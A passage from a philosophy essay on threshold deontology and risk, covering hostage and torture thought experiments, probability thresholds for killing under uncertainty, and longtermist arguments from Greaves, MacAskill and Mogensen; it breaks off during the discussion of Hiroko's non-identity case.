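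Chelsea Rosenthal finds a different source for the threshold in uncertainty about morality itself. She argues that someone who can't decide between rival moral theories may have good reason to act as though threshold deontology were true. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose you give a probability of 10 percent to strict consequentialism and 90 percent to the view that killing is always wrong, and you think that if it is wrong, it is as serious a mistake as letting 100 people die. Killing one person to save $n$ is then the smaller expected mistake when

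$$0.1 \times (n - 1) \ge 0.9 \times 100, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge 901.$$

The number 901 follows from how confident you are in each theory and how serious you think each mistake would be, so it isn't arbitrary. But you have to compare mistakes across theories that measure them differently, which is at least as hard as the comparison Ellis objects to. The result also depends on treating a wrongful killing as only finitely serious. An absolutist who considers it infinitely serious will never reach the threshold, however small her confidence in absolutism.

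Ellis and Alexander are therefore right that nobody has justified a particular threshold, but it doesn't follow that every threshold is wrong. Someone who is sure that it is wrong to kill one person to save two, and right to kill one to save a billion, has good reason to believe that a threshold exists, even if she can't say where it is.

### The hundredth hostage

Alexander describes cases that would raise problems for threshold deontology even if everyone agreed on the threshold. He assumes that police may torture an innocent person to save 100 lives but not 99.

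In one case, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in different places, each with a bomb that will go off at noon. The police torture his innocent mother on live television until he reveals where one hostage is. If the threshold is 100 lives, it seems the police must now stop, because only 99 people are still in danger. The torture has then saved one life, which would never have justified it, and the other 99 hostages counted only towards reaching the threshold.

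Cook replies that the police should carry on, even when only one hostage is left. They had permission to torture because doing so would save 100 people, and that is still true of the torture as a whole.

This avoids Alexander's conclusion but makes the past matter in a strange way. Suppose a new officer takes over when one hostage remains. He has to decide whether to torture a woman to save that hostage, and he cannot affect what happens to the other 99. Cook would have him torture her because of what his colleagues have already achieved.

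A threshold deontologist can do better by measuring the torture that remains. Suppose 100 lives justify an hour of torture, the threshold is proportional to the harm, and the terrorist gives up one hostage every 36 seconds. After the first hostage is free, 99 lives are at stake and 59 minutes and 24 seconds of torture remain, which is what 99 lives justify. The police can continue at every stage without appealing to the past. However, they could also torture someone for 36 seconds to save a single life. Anyone who finds this unacceptable can add a large fixed amount to the threshold for starting to torture someone. The officer who takes over late isn't starting the torture, so he wouldn't have to meet that part of the threshold again and could continue in order to save the last hostage.

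In the next case, the terrorist holds only 99 hostages, all near one bomb. A man in a wheelchair is close enough that the explosion might injure him but not kill him. The police trick him into moving nearer. That puts 100 people in mortal danger, so the police torture the terrorist's mother, the terrorist reveals the bomb's location, and everybody survives. The man in the wheelchair is better off too, because he escapes the risk of injury.

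Cook has a good answer to this. Luring someone into mortal danger also breaks a constraint, and the police do it to use him as a means of justifying torture. Saving 100 people is only just enough to justify the torture, so it can't justify both wrongs. Saving a million people could justify both.

The reply is less helpful if nobody lures the man. Suppose he volunteers to move closer. Alexander thinks a threshold deontologist should deny that people can reach a threshold by volunteering, and Cook agrees. This seems right, because otherwise a determined group could get an innocent woman tortured by walking towards a bomb. But if the man moves closer by taking a wrong turning, nobody has chosen to put his life at stake. There is no obvious reason not to count it, so whether the mother may be tortured depends on an accident.

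In any theory where numbers matter, one more person can change which act is right. A strict consequentialist choosing between saving two groups of 100 will save whichever group a stranger joins. Alexander could reply that the consequentialist's two options were almost equally good to begin with, whereas torture goes from being a terrible wrong to being permissible. But if a threshold is the point at which two duties are equally stringent, and it is set at 100 people, the duties are almost equally stringent at 99. Torturing someone to save 99 people would then be only slightly worse, all things considered, than refusing. A threshold deontologist can accept that, but she can no longer call every torture below the threshold a moral outrage.

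In Alexander's remaining case, there are again 100 hostages, and the police hold the terrorist's innocent brother and sister. The police aren't sure that torturing one will be enough, so they torture both. By hypothesis, saving 100 lives justifies torturing one innocent person but not two. The question is whose rights the police have violated.

Cook says that if both tortures were necessary, neither was permissible. If one would have been enough, he says, the police did an impersonal moral wrong, one not done to either sibling in particular. This second reply is his least convincing. Deontologists usually object to torture because of what it does to the victim, and a wrong done to nobody in particular looks more like the bad outcomes that consequentialists count.

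It seems better to say that the police wronged both of them. Each can truthfully complain that the police had no justification for torturing them both and that torturing the other alone might have been enough. Alexander's question rests on the assumption that, because the police could permissibly have tortured one of them, one of them must have no complaint about what actually happened, but threshold deontology does not require this.

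### What is permissible beyond the threshold

Alexander's deepest objection is that an innocent person, whom nobody may use as a resource for others below the threshold, apparently becomes such a resource above it. If we may not kill her because she doesn't exist for other people's benefit, it is hard to see how the number of other people could change that.

Johnson answers that the constraint still applies beyond the threshold, and that we can see this in how a decent person would feel. She compares Janik, who must kill one person to save 10,001, with Claudia, a rich entrepreneur who saves 10,000 people by giving away a million dollars. Both save 10,000 lives on balance. Claudia can be proud and excited, but we would think something was wrong with Janik if he felt the same. We would expect him to hesitate, mourn, and perhaps create a memorial to the person he killed.

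She calls this feeling tragic remorse, a term she takes from Stephen de Wijze. The feeling differs from the regret of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, because Janik killed deliberately. It also differs from ordinary remorse, because Janik shouldn't have done anything else.

This describes the moral difference between the two cases well. But it concerns how Janik should treat the bystander's memory, while Alexander's objection is about the bystander's life, which a killer's remorse does little to protect. Johnson also admits that consequentialists might be able to account for the same emotions.

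A better reply to Alexander depends on whether the threshold is a fixed number of lives or a multiple of the number killed. If the constraint disappears once 1,000 lives are at stake, we may kill 999 people to save 1,000, and his description of the victims as resources seems fair. Moore's dam encourages this reading, since the dam doesn't hold back water that reaches the top. With a multiple, the constraint limits us however high the stakes are. Someone who may kill one person to save 1,000 may not kill a second unless this saves another 1,000. She must also look for a way to save them that kills nobody. The victims still die for others, but people don't become resources to be used however would do the most good.

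Even so, a threshold set as a multiple permits killing many people when the human race is at stake. If we must save at least 1,000 people for each person we kill, we may kill up to 8 million to prevent 8 billion deaths, and counting future people would raise that limit enormously.

### Thresholds in ordinary judgement

Cook's proposal to survey people's judgements assumes that they have thresholds, and some experiments suggest that they do. In 2006, Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon published a set of experiments that began by using teacups to test whether moral rules influence people even when nothing upsetting is at stake. A mother forbids her children to break any cups. In one version, a boy diverts a toy train so that it breaks one cup instead of five. In another, a girl throws a cup at a toy truck to stop it from running over five. People distinguished between the two acts much as they do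 between diverting a runaway trolley and pushing someone in front of it.

Nichols and Mallon then raised the stakes with a case in which a train is carrying a virus that could kill billions of people if it escaped, and somebody can prevent this only by pushing a man onto the track. Participants tended to say that pushing him broke a moral rule but was not wrong, all things considered. This is close to Johnson's view that a constraint still applies to someone who permissibly infringes it. It fits less well with the idea that the constraint disappears beyond the threshold.

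A comparison between five lives and billions can't show where a threshold lies or what form it takes. Later researchers therefore varied how many people an act would kill and save, and how likely each outcome was. Participants became more willing to accept killing as the ratio of lives saved to lives lost increased, and the researchers concluded that the answers fit threshold deontology. The ratio affected the answers more than the difference between the two numbers did, so the answers fit the multiple better than the surplus. The multiple is also the better formula for other reasons.

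But we can infer little about individuals from a smooth rise in a group's average. If some participants would kill to save ten people, others to save 1,000 and a few under no circumstances, the average would rise gradually even though each person had either a sharp threshold or none. To find out whether one person has a threshold, researchers have to ask her about many numbers, and her answers may depend on which numbers she sees first. Even if her answers were consistent, researchers would learn only where she stops objecting, and Alexander would still want to know why she stops there.

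## Shooting a skier to stop an avalanche: constraints when outcomes are uncertain

In the cases so far, the person deciding whether to break a constraint has mostly known that the victim is innocent and that the act will work. In real life, she would often be unsure of both. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, start with doubt about the victim. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him dead. He may be doing it on purpose, or he may have no idea that anyone is below. Suppose morality permits killing a murderous attacker to save his victims, but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers others through no fault of his own. How sure must someone be that the skier intends to kill before she may shoot him?

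Huemer (2010) points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that many absolutists would let her shoot even an innocent skier, so he prefers the example of punishing a defendant who may not have committed the crime. Both cases raise the same problem. If we require certainty of guilt, nobody may ever shoot a skier or convict a defendant. If the constraint applies only when we are certain that the person is innocent, it hardly ever applies. The obvious compromise is a probability threshold, such as allowing her to shoot if she is at least 95 percent sure that the skier is guilty.

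### Two shots that each pass

Now add a second skier on another slope, whose avalanche will kill a different ten people. She is 96 percent sure that each skier is guilty, and the two probabilities are independent. Each shot passes the test. But the probability that both skiers are guilty is only

$$0.96 \times 0.96 \approx 0.92,$$

so shooting both fails it. She may shoot the first skier and she may shoot the second, but she may not shoot both, even though neither shot affects the other.

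She could say that the first shot uses up most of the risk she may take. Huemer replies that a jury that had convicted one defendant with a 4 percent chance of innocence might then have to be 99 percent sure of guilt to convict the next, while a new jury could still convict at 95 percent. No large country could run a criminal justice system under such a limit on total risk. Even if its courts convicted only people who were 99.995 percent likely to be guilty, the chance that they had punished at least one innocent person would pass 5 percent after about 1,000 convictions.

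Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, suggests that we should apply the test to each choice separately, never to the pair. He thinks she would still be making two choices if she killed both skiers with one bullet, just as someone can carry out two decisions by pressing one button. But if she can't shoot them separately, she has only one choice, which fails the test at 92 percent. So she may kill both with one bullet only if she could have used two. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive but thinks every absolutist has to accept something at least as bad.

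The problem extends beyond limits on probability. Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that it affects any theory that absolutely forbids some risky acts based on each act alone, however the theory measures risk. Under any such theory, permissible risks can add up to a forbidden one. Theories that compare an act with its alternatives can avoid this result.

The choice of 95 percent also needs a justification. Tarsney derives a different threshold from stochastic dominance, the principle Wilkinson uses to defend fanaticism. Suppose someone may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather go to a ball game. An absolutist about promises ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as painting having promised, going to the game having not promised, painting having not promised, and going to the game having promised. If the chance that he promised is at least 50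 percent, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some, so he has to paint. Below 50 percent, this no longer holds. This threshold isn't arbitrary, but it is far too lenient for serious wrongs, since a judge could punish someone who was 49 percent likely to be innocent. Tarsney replies that 50 percent is only a minimum, and that deontologists may have other grounds for demanding more.

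### What each skier could object to

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, reply that the two shots pose no problem if constraints come from what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object that he has a 4 percent chance of being innocent, but nobody has an 8 percent chance, so nobody has a stronger objection to the two shots together. The same reasoning permits criminal trials, because a country that is sure to convict some innocent people can still keep the risk to each person small.

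The drawback of limiting the risk to each individual is that an agent can stay within the limit by spreading the risk over enough people. Suppose nobody may impose more than a 10 percent risk of wrongful death on anyone. In Huemer's example, a soldier can end a just war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He could instead end it by having a computer destroy one of ten cities at random, killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a 10 percent risk, so the rule allows him to destroy a city but not to shoot the brother.

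Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, describes a case with even smaller individual risks. If I drive to buy running shoes, I will release a virus that is almost certain to kill exactly one person somewhere in the world. Each person's risk is about one in 7 billion, which is presumably low enough for me to impose on someone for the sake of new shoes. Yet I plainly may not drive to the shop. As with the victim chosen by lot from everyone alive, looking only at each person's risk beforehand ignores that somebody will die.

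### Acts that are permissible only one at a time

Tenenbaum thinks deontologists shouldn't base their rules on probabilities at all. He holds that killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk differ in kind, not just in degree. If he is a bad enough shot, a passenger in his car might be more likely to die than someone he fires at from ten metres away, but he would count only the shooting as endangering someone.

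On this approach, she may shoot a skier if she knows that he is guilty. That rule contains no probabilities that could add up to something forbidden. But a similar puzzle arises on a larger scale. A soldier might know, each time he shoots, that his target is an enemy combatant, and also know that he will eventually make a mistake if the war is long enough.

Tenenbaum accepts that a series of acts can be wrong even though each would be permissible by itself. He imagines bringing his dog to an office where one colleague is allergic to dogs, though he doesn't know which one. The colleague would have a reaction only if stuck in the lift with him and the dog, which is so unlikely that he may bring it. If he then becomes the lift operator, each ride with the dog is as safe as before, but he may not ride up and down with it all day for years.

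This seems right about the lift, and it makes the skier problem look less like a contradiction. It doesn't settle how many rides are too many, but Tenenbaum doesn't think there is a precise answer.

### Multiplying the constraint by its probability

A threshold deontologist can avoid the problem more easily than an absolutist. As Huemer points out, if a certain violation of a constraint gives her a reason of finite weight $W$ against an act, it is natural to say that a probability $q$ of violating it gives her a reason of weight $q \times W$. Suppose killing one innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 1,000 lives, and ignore the loss to a guilty skier. If $q$ is the probability that the skier is innocent, she may shoot him to save ten people when

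$$10 \ge q \times 1{,}000, \quad \text{so} \quad q \le 0.01.$$

With two skiers, she saves 20 people and doubles the expected number of innocent people she kills, so the condition is still $q \le 0.01$. If each shot is permissible on its own, both are permissible together. She has to be at least 99 percent sure of each skier's guilt, but the number of skiers and bullets no longer matters.

Tarsney gives an argument against absolutism that supports this approach. Suppose someone may run a 1 percent risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten. Then presumably 1,000 people in different places may each do the same, and so may one person on 1,000 occasions. She may also do it 1,000 times at once, by pressing 1,000 buttons or a single master button. In expectation, she will kill ten innocent people and save 10,000. It is hard to see why it should matter if she then learns that exactly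 ten will die, or even learns their names. If it doesn't, she may knowingly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000.

Tarsney thinks an absolutist should object to the step that combines 1,000 separate choices into one, but a threshold deontologist doesn't need to. Anyone who accepts the 1 percent risk and every later step has to accept a threshold of at most 1,000 lives for each person killed. This partly answers Ellis's complaint that we have no basis for choosing a number.

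Tarsney also thinks multiplying by probabilities gives up most of what made deontology distinctive. Seth Lazar has tried to build a decision theory for deontologists on broadly these lines, but his *Anton's Game* (2016) explores the shortcomings of a simple expected-value approach when the same choice recurs.

Lazar's podcast *Ethics and Expectations* describes a choice of this kind. A trolley will kill whoever is on the main track unless someone pulls a lever. The lever sends it at random either to a siding, where it stops, or round a loop, where it kills whoever is there and returns to the lever. Suppose there are five people on the main track, nobody on the siding and a new person on the loop each time, with even odds between the siding and the loop. If she keeps pulling the lever, the expected number of deaths $E$ satisfies

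$$E = \tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12 (1 + E), \quad \text{so} \quad E = 1.$$

If killing one to save five is permissible here, so is pulling the lever. But there is a 1 in 32 chance that the trolley goes round five times in a row, by which point she has killed five people and saved nobody. The expected number of further deaths is still one if she carries on, compared with five if she stops. Under an expected-value rule, she should therefore pull again, however many people she has already killed. *Anton's Game* raises the question of whether earlier losses should count.

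### Killing for a one-in-a-trillion chance

Expected value causes a much bigger problem when the benefits are uncertain. Consider again the killing that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a trillion. The victim is certainly innocent, so the constraint counts in full. With $10^{16}$ future lives at stake, Bostrom's lowest estimate, the killing saves

$$10^{-12} \times 10^{16} = 10{,}000$$

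lives in expectation, ten times as many as a threshold of 1,000 requires. If expected lives count towards the threshold, the killing is permissible. Yet the probability that it makes no difference to humanity's survival is 99.9999999999 percent.

The threshold would also allow a million such killings, since they would save 10 billion lives in expectation, which is still 10,000 for each victim. But there would be a 999,999 in a million chance that a million people had died without saving anyone.

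The table compares a strict consequentialist with deontologists who count expected lives towards thresholds of different sizes. It shows the smallest reduction in extinction risk that would lead each of them to kill one person. (At exactly the reduction shown in the first row, the strict consequentialist is indifferent.)

| Lives that must be saved for each person killed | If 8 billion lives are at stake | If $10^{16}$ lives are at stake |
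|---|---|---|
| 1 (strict consequentialism) | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 billion | 1 in 8 | 1 in 10 million |

If only people alive today count, the threshold matters a great deal. Someone who would kill only to save at least a billion lives in expectation would need to lower the risk by at least 12.5 percentage points. With $10^{16}$ lives at stake, a reduction of one in 10 million would be enough.

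The strict consequentialist and the deontologist with a threshold of 1,000 now disagree about killing one person only if the killing lowers the risk by between one in 10 quadrillion and one in 10 trillion. Nobody could estimate the effect of a killing on human survival that precisely, so in practice they agree.

They still disagree about how many people to kill. For a one-in-a-trillion reduction, the strict consequentialist would kill just under 10,000 people and the deontologist only ten. But this difference also disappears as the number of future lives grows. With $10^{52}$ lives at stake, the same reduction saves $10^{40}$ lives in expectation, so requiring 1,000 lives saved per victim would not protect any of the 8 billion people alive today.

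The deontologist might add that killing is only permissible, whereas the strict consequentialist thinks it is required. Many deontologists believe that people may sometimes protect their own interests even if this is worse overall. Lazar argues in *Deontological Decision Theory and Agent-Centered Options* that accommodating such permissions requires changing the decision rule as well as the values it uses. A permission to refuse would spare the conscience of someone who didn't want to kill, but it wouldn't protect the victim from someone who was willing to.

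A threshold deontologist who wants to protect the victim must therefore stop treating expected lives saved as equivalent to lives she is sure to save.

### Requiring a high chance of success

The simplest change is to require, much as Nagel did, that the killing have a high chance of averting the disaster, say 95 percent. The killing with a one-in-a-trillion chance fails this test, however many future lives are at stake.

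Tenenbaum's approach suggests a rationale for the requirement. He thinks people can usually do something intentionally only if they know they can do it. Someone can buy a lottery ticket in the hope of winning, but she can't win the lottery intentionally. Likewise, a person who kills somebody for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving humanity is killing in the hope of saving humanity, not saving humanity at the victim's expense. An exception that lets people kill to save humanity needn't cover her act.

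However, the requirement causes problems when many acts are needed and each is unlikely to make the difference. Suppose a bomb will kill all 8 billion people tomorrow. It has 1,000 detonators, each inside a different innocent person, and the only way to disable a detonator is to kill the person carrying it. Only one detonator is live, but nobody can tell which. Killing all 1,000 people is certain to save everybody else, almost 8 million people for each victim. Yet each killing has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the difference, so the requirement forbids each one. If we apply the requirement to the whole plan instead, it allows killing 950 people but not 949.

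The skier problem also arises in reverse, when acts that each fail the test pass it together. Huemer describes a version without killing. A donor thinks that a great work of art is worth more than any amount of relief for the poor, provided that the chance of getting one is high enough. Two artists each need $10,000, and each has slightly too low a chance of producing a masterpiece. On the donor's view, it would be wrong to support just one of them but right to support both, because the chance that at least one succeeds is high enough.

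If a killing needed only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, each of the 1,000 killings in the bomb case would meet the requirement, and the one-in-a-trillion killing would still fail it. But if there were 100,000 detonators, each killing would fail it again, although the whole plan would save almost 80,000 people for each victim.

Deontologists may already need to ignore small probabilities for a different reason. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that absolutist theories can give enough guidance about risk if we ignore small enough chances of violating a duty. Otherwise, these theories would forbid anyone to drive a car. Someone who ignores a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing a pedestrian can hardly insist that a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving humanity justifies killing someone. But a trillion such drives would probably kill somebody, so she can't ignore the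 risk when setting the rules for everyone's driving, even if she may ignore it on a single trip.

### Requiring necessity and imminence

A threshold deontologist could also add two conditions from the law of self-defence to her threshold. In general, people may use deadly force against an attacker only if nothing less would stop him, and traditionally only if the attack is imminent. Shooting a skier who is about to start an avalanche meets both conditions. But the law doesn't normally let people kill innocent bystanders, so she would be using the conditions for a purpose they weren't designed for.

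Lee-Stronach describes a condition, which he compares to necessity, for forced choices between two equally good acts. If one is less wrongful, only that one is permissible. This condition would probably forbid the one-in-a-trillion killing in real life. On the invented figures used earlier, where $1,000 lowers the risk of extinction by one in 10 billion, a $10 donation lowers it by as much as the killing would. The killing is therefore unnecessary as long as anyone has $10 left to give.

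If there is no harmless alternative, whether the killing passes depends on what it has to be necessary for. It passes if it only has to be necessary for removing that trillionth of the risk, since it may be the only way to do so. On a stricter reading, it has to be necessary for humanity's survival. It fails that test, because humanity will almost certainly meet the same fate either way. But the stricter reading is also a problem in the detonator case. Killing all 1,000 people is the only way to be sure of saving humanity, but only one of the killings is needed and nobody knows which, so each killing is probably unnecessary.

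Requiring the danger to be imminent rules out killing now to prevent an extinction that might happen in 2090. But the main reason to wait until a danger is imminent is that a better solution might turn up. If the bomb won't go off until 2090 but the people carrying the detonators will be out of reach after tonight, waiting achieves nothing. We could instead require that this be the last chance to act, but that is really the necessity requirement again. The imminence requirement is even harder to apply to a risk that grows through many small additions, since no single addition is an imminent catastrophe and the total may become one only when it is too late.

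Neither condition specifies how sure we must be that it is met. The law usually requires a reasonable belief. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, objects that informal standards like this often leave the question unanswered, because they amount to saying that a risk is permissible when it is reasonable. If we replace "reasonable" with a probability such as 95 percent, the problem of the two skiers returns.

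### Capping the stakes

A threshold deontologist could instead keep expected value but cap the number of lives that count towards justifying a killing. If the cap is 8 billion, the killing with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success saves an expected 0.008 lives that count, far below the threshold of 1,000, however many future people are at stake.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that moral absolutism can deal with risk by using orthodox expected utility theory, and a cap is one way to do this. Suppose curing any number of headaches is worth at most a thousandth of a life. Then a 1 in 500 chance of saving a life outweighs curing any number of headaches, but curing enough headaches can outweigh a 1 in 10,000 chance. A threshold deontologist can cap only what counts towards breaking a constraint and still count every future life when she decides which charity to support. Capping the value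 of lives themselves would bring back the problem about distant massacres.

The cap handles many small acts better than the other proposals do. Each of the 1,000 killings that might stop the bomb saves about 8 million lives in expectation, whether we judge it alone or average over all of them, so both the single act and the plan pass. A million killings that each have a one-in-a-trillion chance of working save only 8,000 lives that count in expectation, of the billion required, so they fail both separately and together.

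Problems arise when the stakes exceed the cap. Suppose the cap were a million lives, and two dams were about to burst, each above a city of a million people. Someone who saved the cities through two separate acts could permissibly kill up to 1,000 people in each act, but someone who saved both through a single act could kill only 1,000 in all.

The cap also permits killing for a fairly small chance of preventing extinction. An act that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 people alive today in expectation, so it would be permitted even though it would almost certainly achieve nothing. Someone who finds that unacceptable could also require a minimum chance of success, but the detonator problem would then return.

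The cap needs a justification too. If she chooses it because larger numbers don't feel any worse, scope insensitivity makes that feeling an unreliable guide. Eight billion is less arbitrary, because it is roughly the number of people who would die if humanity ended today. But if she counts future lives when she gives to charity, she needs a reason to leave them out here. One possible reason is that people who may never exist have no claim that could justify killing someone who does exist.

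## Harming people now for people who may never exist

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent other people from being born. Someone who dies loses the rest of her life, but nobody loses anything when a person is never conceived. It is therefore hard to see how the claim of a person who is never conceived could justify killing someone who exists.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters morally through how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway, and not creating someone wrongs nobody. A person who holds this view can still consider extinction a terrible disaster, but only because 8 billion people would die. Many people seem to think this way. According to City Journal's review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher Kieran Setiya disagrees with Parfit and finds it natural to think that wiping out 99 percent of humanity would be almost as bad as wiping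 out everyone.

### When future people decide the verdict

If only people alive today count, the killing that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a trillion saves 0.008 lives in expectation. A killing that lowered it by one in a million would save 8,000. The table shows who would approve of each killing, with and without Bostrom's $10^{16}$ future lives.

| Reduction in risk | Who counts | Expected lives saved | Strict consequentialist | Threshold of 1,000 | Threshold of 1 million |
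|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | People alive today | 0.008 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| 1 in a trillion | Future people too | 10,000 | Kills | Kills | Refuses |
| 1 in a million | People alive today | 8,000 | Kills | Kills | Refuses |
| 1 in a million | Future people too | 10 billion | Kills | Kills | Kills |

For the smaller reduction, the strict consequentialist and the deontologist with a threshold of 1,000 would kill only if future people count. For the larger one, both would kill even if future people don't count, and only the deontologist with a threshold of a million would change their verdict. Leaving future people out therefore prevents killings for minute reductions in risk, but it doesn't stop the first two from killing when there is a 99.9999 percent chance that the killing achieves nothing.

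A compromise would be to give future lives some weight, but less than deaths averted. If a life that never begins counts for a fraction $w$ of a death, the expected number of lives saved is

$$p \times (8 \times 10^{9} + wN).$$

With $p$ at one in a trillion and $N$ at $10^{16}$, the killing reaches a threshold of 1,000 only if $w$ is about 0.1 or more. But with Bostrom's $10^{52}$ lives, a weight of $10^{-37}$ is enough. Only a weight of zero protects the victim however large the future is. Even that may not be enough if the person deciding is unsure that zero is the right weight. If she handles moral uncertainty by calculating expected value, a one-in-a-billion chance that future lives count fully has the same effect as a weight of one in a billion.

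### What a person-affecting view permits

Giving zero weight to people who may never exist also changes which risks are worth taking. If people alive today have an average of 40 years left, extinction would take about $3.2 \times 10^{11}$ years of life from them. Bostrom's lowest estimate of future life is $10^{18}$ years, about 3 million times as much. Someone who ignores those future years could accept a high risk of extinction if existing people had enough to gain.

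Suppose a new technology will kill everyone immediately with probability $q$, and otherwise extend everyone's remaining life from 40 years to $L$. Existing people gain years of life in expectation if

$$(1-q)L > 40, \quad \text{so} \quad q < 1 - \frac{40}{L}.$$

If the technology doubles people's remaining years from 40 to 80, the gamble is worth taking at any risk of extinction below 50 percent. If it gives them 1,000 years, the limit rises to 96 percent. Bostrom treated existing people's hopes of a very long life as a reason to be careful, but they can also be a reason to gamble.

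A person-affecting view also gives an individual little protection against a strict consequentialist. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly two every second. If a safe technology would prevent nearly all these deaths, bringing it forward by ten seconds would save almost 20 people. A strict consequentialist who cared only about existing people would kill one person to do that, so protecting the victim requires a moral constraint whether or not future people count.

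### People whose existence depends on what we do

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, rely on the claim that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. A person-affecting theorist can agree. If someone buries a canister of poison that will leak in 200 years and kill a child who would have existed anyway, he wrongs that child as much as he would wrong a child he poisoned today. But the claim is about things that happen, so we can't infer from it how bad it is if a person never exists.

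However, whether a particular person exists in the distant future almost always depends on what we do. Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm, so anything that changes when people meet or conceive also changes who is born. This leads to the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. If a choice leaves future people badly off, but they would not have existed otherwise, it isn't obvious that the choice has wronged them.

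Climate policy poses a problem for person-affecting views. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) point out that almost all the expected damage from climate change will fall on people who are not yet born, and that any policy to reduce it will change who those people are. If a cleaner policy would have led to different people being born, nobody alive in 2200 can claim that it would have made them better off. Yet governments plainly ought to act on climate change, and Greaves and MacAskill think a view that implies otherwise must be wrong.

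This is a good objection to ignoring everybody whose existence depends on our choices, but it doesn't show that extinction is bad because of the lives it prevents. We could hold that we should try to make life go well for whoever is alive in 2200, without thinking that we have to make sure anybody is alive then. Under Parfit's principle, if two possible populations are the same size, the one with the higher average well-being is better, other things being equal. The principle allows this view because it doesn't compare a populated future with an empty one.

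### The stakes-sensitivity argument

Even if a long future would be enormously good, it may not follow that we ought to bring it about. Greaves and MacAskill try to close this gap with the appeal to high stakes that Heikkinen criticises. Their full argument is as follows, where a prerogative is a permission to favour one's own interests:

1. When the stakes are very high, there are no serious constraints against acting and the relevant prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose a near-best option.
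2. The most important decisions people face today meet these conditions.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose a near-best option.

They have already argued that the near-best options in such decisions are the ones near-best for the far future. If so, we ought to choose one of them.

The first premise is the stakes-sensitivity principle. They defend it by citing Kant's view that we may not lie even to save a friend's life, which most people reject because too much is at stake. They also point to wartime, when people may have to give up luxuries, life with their families and even their safety. For the second premise, they rely mainly on decisions about where to donate and which career to choose. For example, someone who funds pandemic preparedness instead of bednets breaks no constraint and gives up little.

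As stated, the principle does not justify grave harm. Greaves and MacAskill allow that some acts, such as torture, may be wrong however much is at stake. The principle also does not cover killing an innocent person to lower the risk of extinction, because there is a serious constraint against it. Wilkinson notes in *How to neglect the long term* that their claim about what we ought to do applies only to decisions that meet these conditions.

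In a footnote, they ask whether their arguments could justify atrocities, such as the use of the guillotine if the French Revolution made the world more liberal and democratic in the long run. They think not, for two reasons. First, absolutism, or something close to it, is much more plausible for such serious constraints, or at least a good expected result is not enough to justify breaking them. Second, there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of good, and France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

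I think these replies are reasonable but incomplete. The first would protect a victim whose death is the only way to reduce the risk, but Greaves and MacAskill don't say what a justification would need beyond expected value, which is what threshold deontologists have trouble specifying. The second doesn't help her, because it concerns the options people usually have. Their principle also doesn't forbid the killing. Someone who believes that high enough stakes override any constraint could accept their estimate of the stakes and conclude that the killing is permissible. This conclusion would rely on that person's own view about thresholds, which isn't part of the argument.

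### Mogensen's case against the Stakes Principle

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen accepts that the options with the best effects on the far future are often the best overall, but doubts that we are obliged to choose them. He was responding to a 2019 draft by Greaves and MacAskill, from which he takes a stronger principle, the Stakes Principle. On this principle, when the stakes are high, constraints and prerogatives tend to be insignificant in comparison, so we ought simply to do whatever is best.

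He first asks what "high stakes" means. If it means high enough to override constraints and prerogatives, the principle is true by definition but doesn't help us identify when the stakes are that high. If it just means that a lot of value is at stake, he thinks the principle is false, and his counterexample is Jones in the transmitter room. With enough viewers, the total value of letting the match continue can be as large as we like, and the spectrum argument suggests that this would be the better outcome. Yet it seems at least permissible to rescue Jones.

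The same small steps don't show that we ought to leave Jones where he is, because, as with limited aggregation, "ought to be done instead of" need not be transitive even if "better than" is. Mogensen illustrates this with a case that Johann Frick adapted from Frances Kamm. A train is about to kill five people, and there are three things we could do:

- turn the train towards one other person, who will die
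- do nothing and let the five die
- push that one person into the train's path, which will stop it but leave him with a life barely worth living.

If the only choice is between turning the train and doing nothing, we ought to turn it. If it is between pushing the man and doing nothing, we ought to do nothing. But if it is between turning the train and pushing him, it isn't true that we ought to turn it, because he would be better off injured by the push than killed by the train.

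The 2021 wording doesn't avoid the problem about Jones. Leaving him there would break no constraint, and neither rescuing him nor waiting need involve any sacrifice by the person deciding. If the audience is large enough, the principle seems to imply that this person ought to wait. Greaves and MacAskill would have to reply that this implication is less counterintuitive than the alternatives.

But Mogensen doesn't think Jones's case settles the debate about the far future. He finds it extremely implausible that we should save one identified patient instead of vaccinating a population no matter how many lives the vaccine would save. He therefore bases his main argument on the non-identity problem.

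### Hiroko's choice

A woman called Hiroko plans to have a child. If she conceives now, an infection will cause the child to be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness makes a life go somewhat less well and invites readers who disagree to imagine another condition. He agrees that it would be better if she waited, but argues that she doesn't have to.

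He compares two other choices. If Hiroko could have only a blind child or no child, she could permissibly have the blind child. If she could have only a sighted child or no child, she could permissibly have none. If both choices are permissible, why would it be wrong for her to have a blind child instead of a sighted one?

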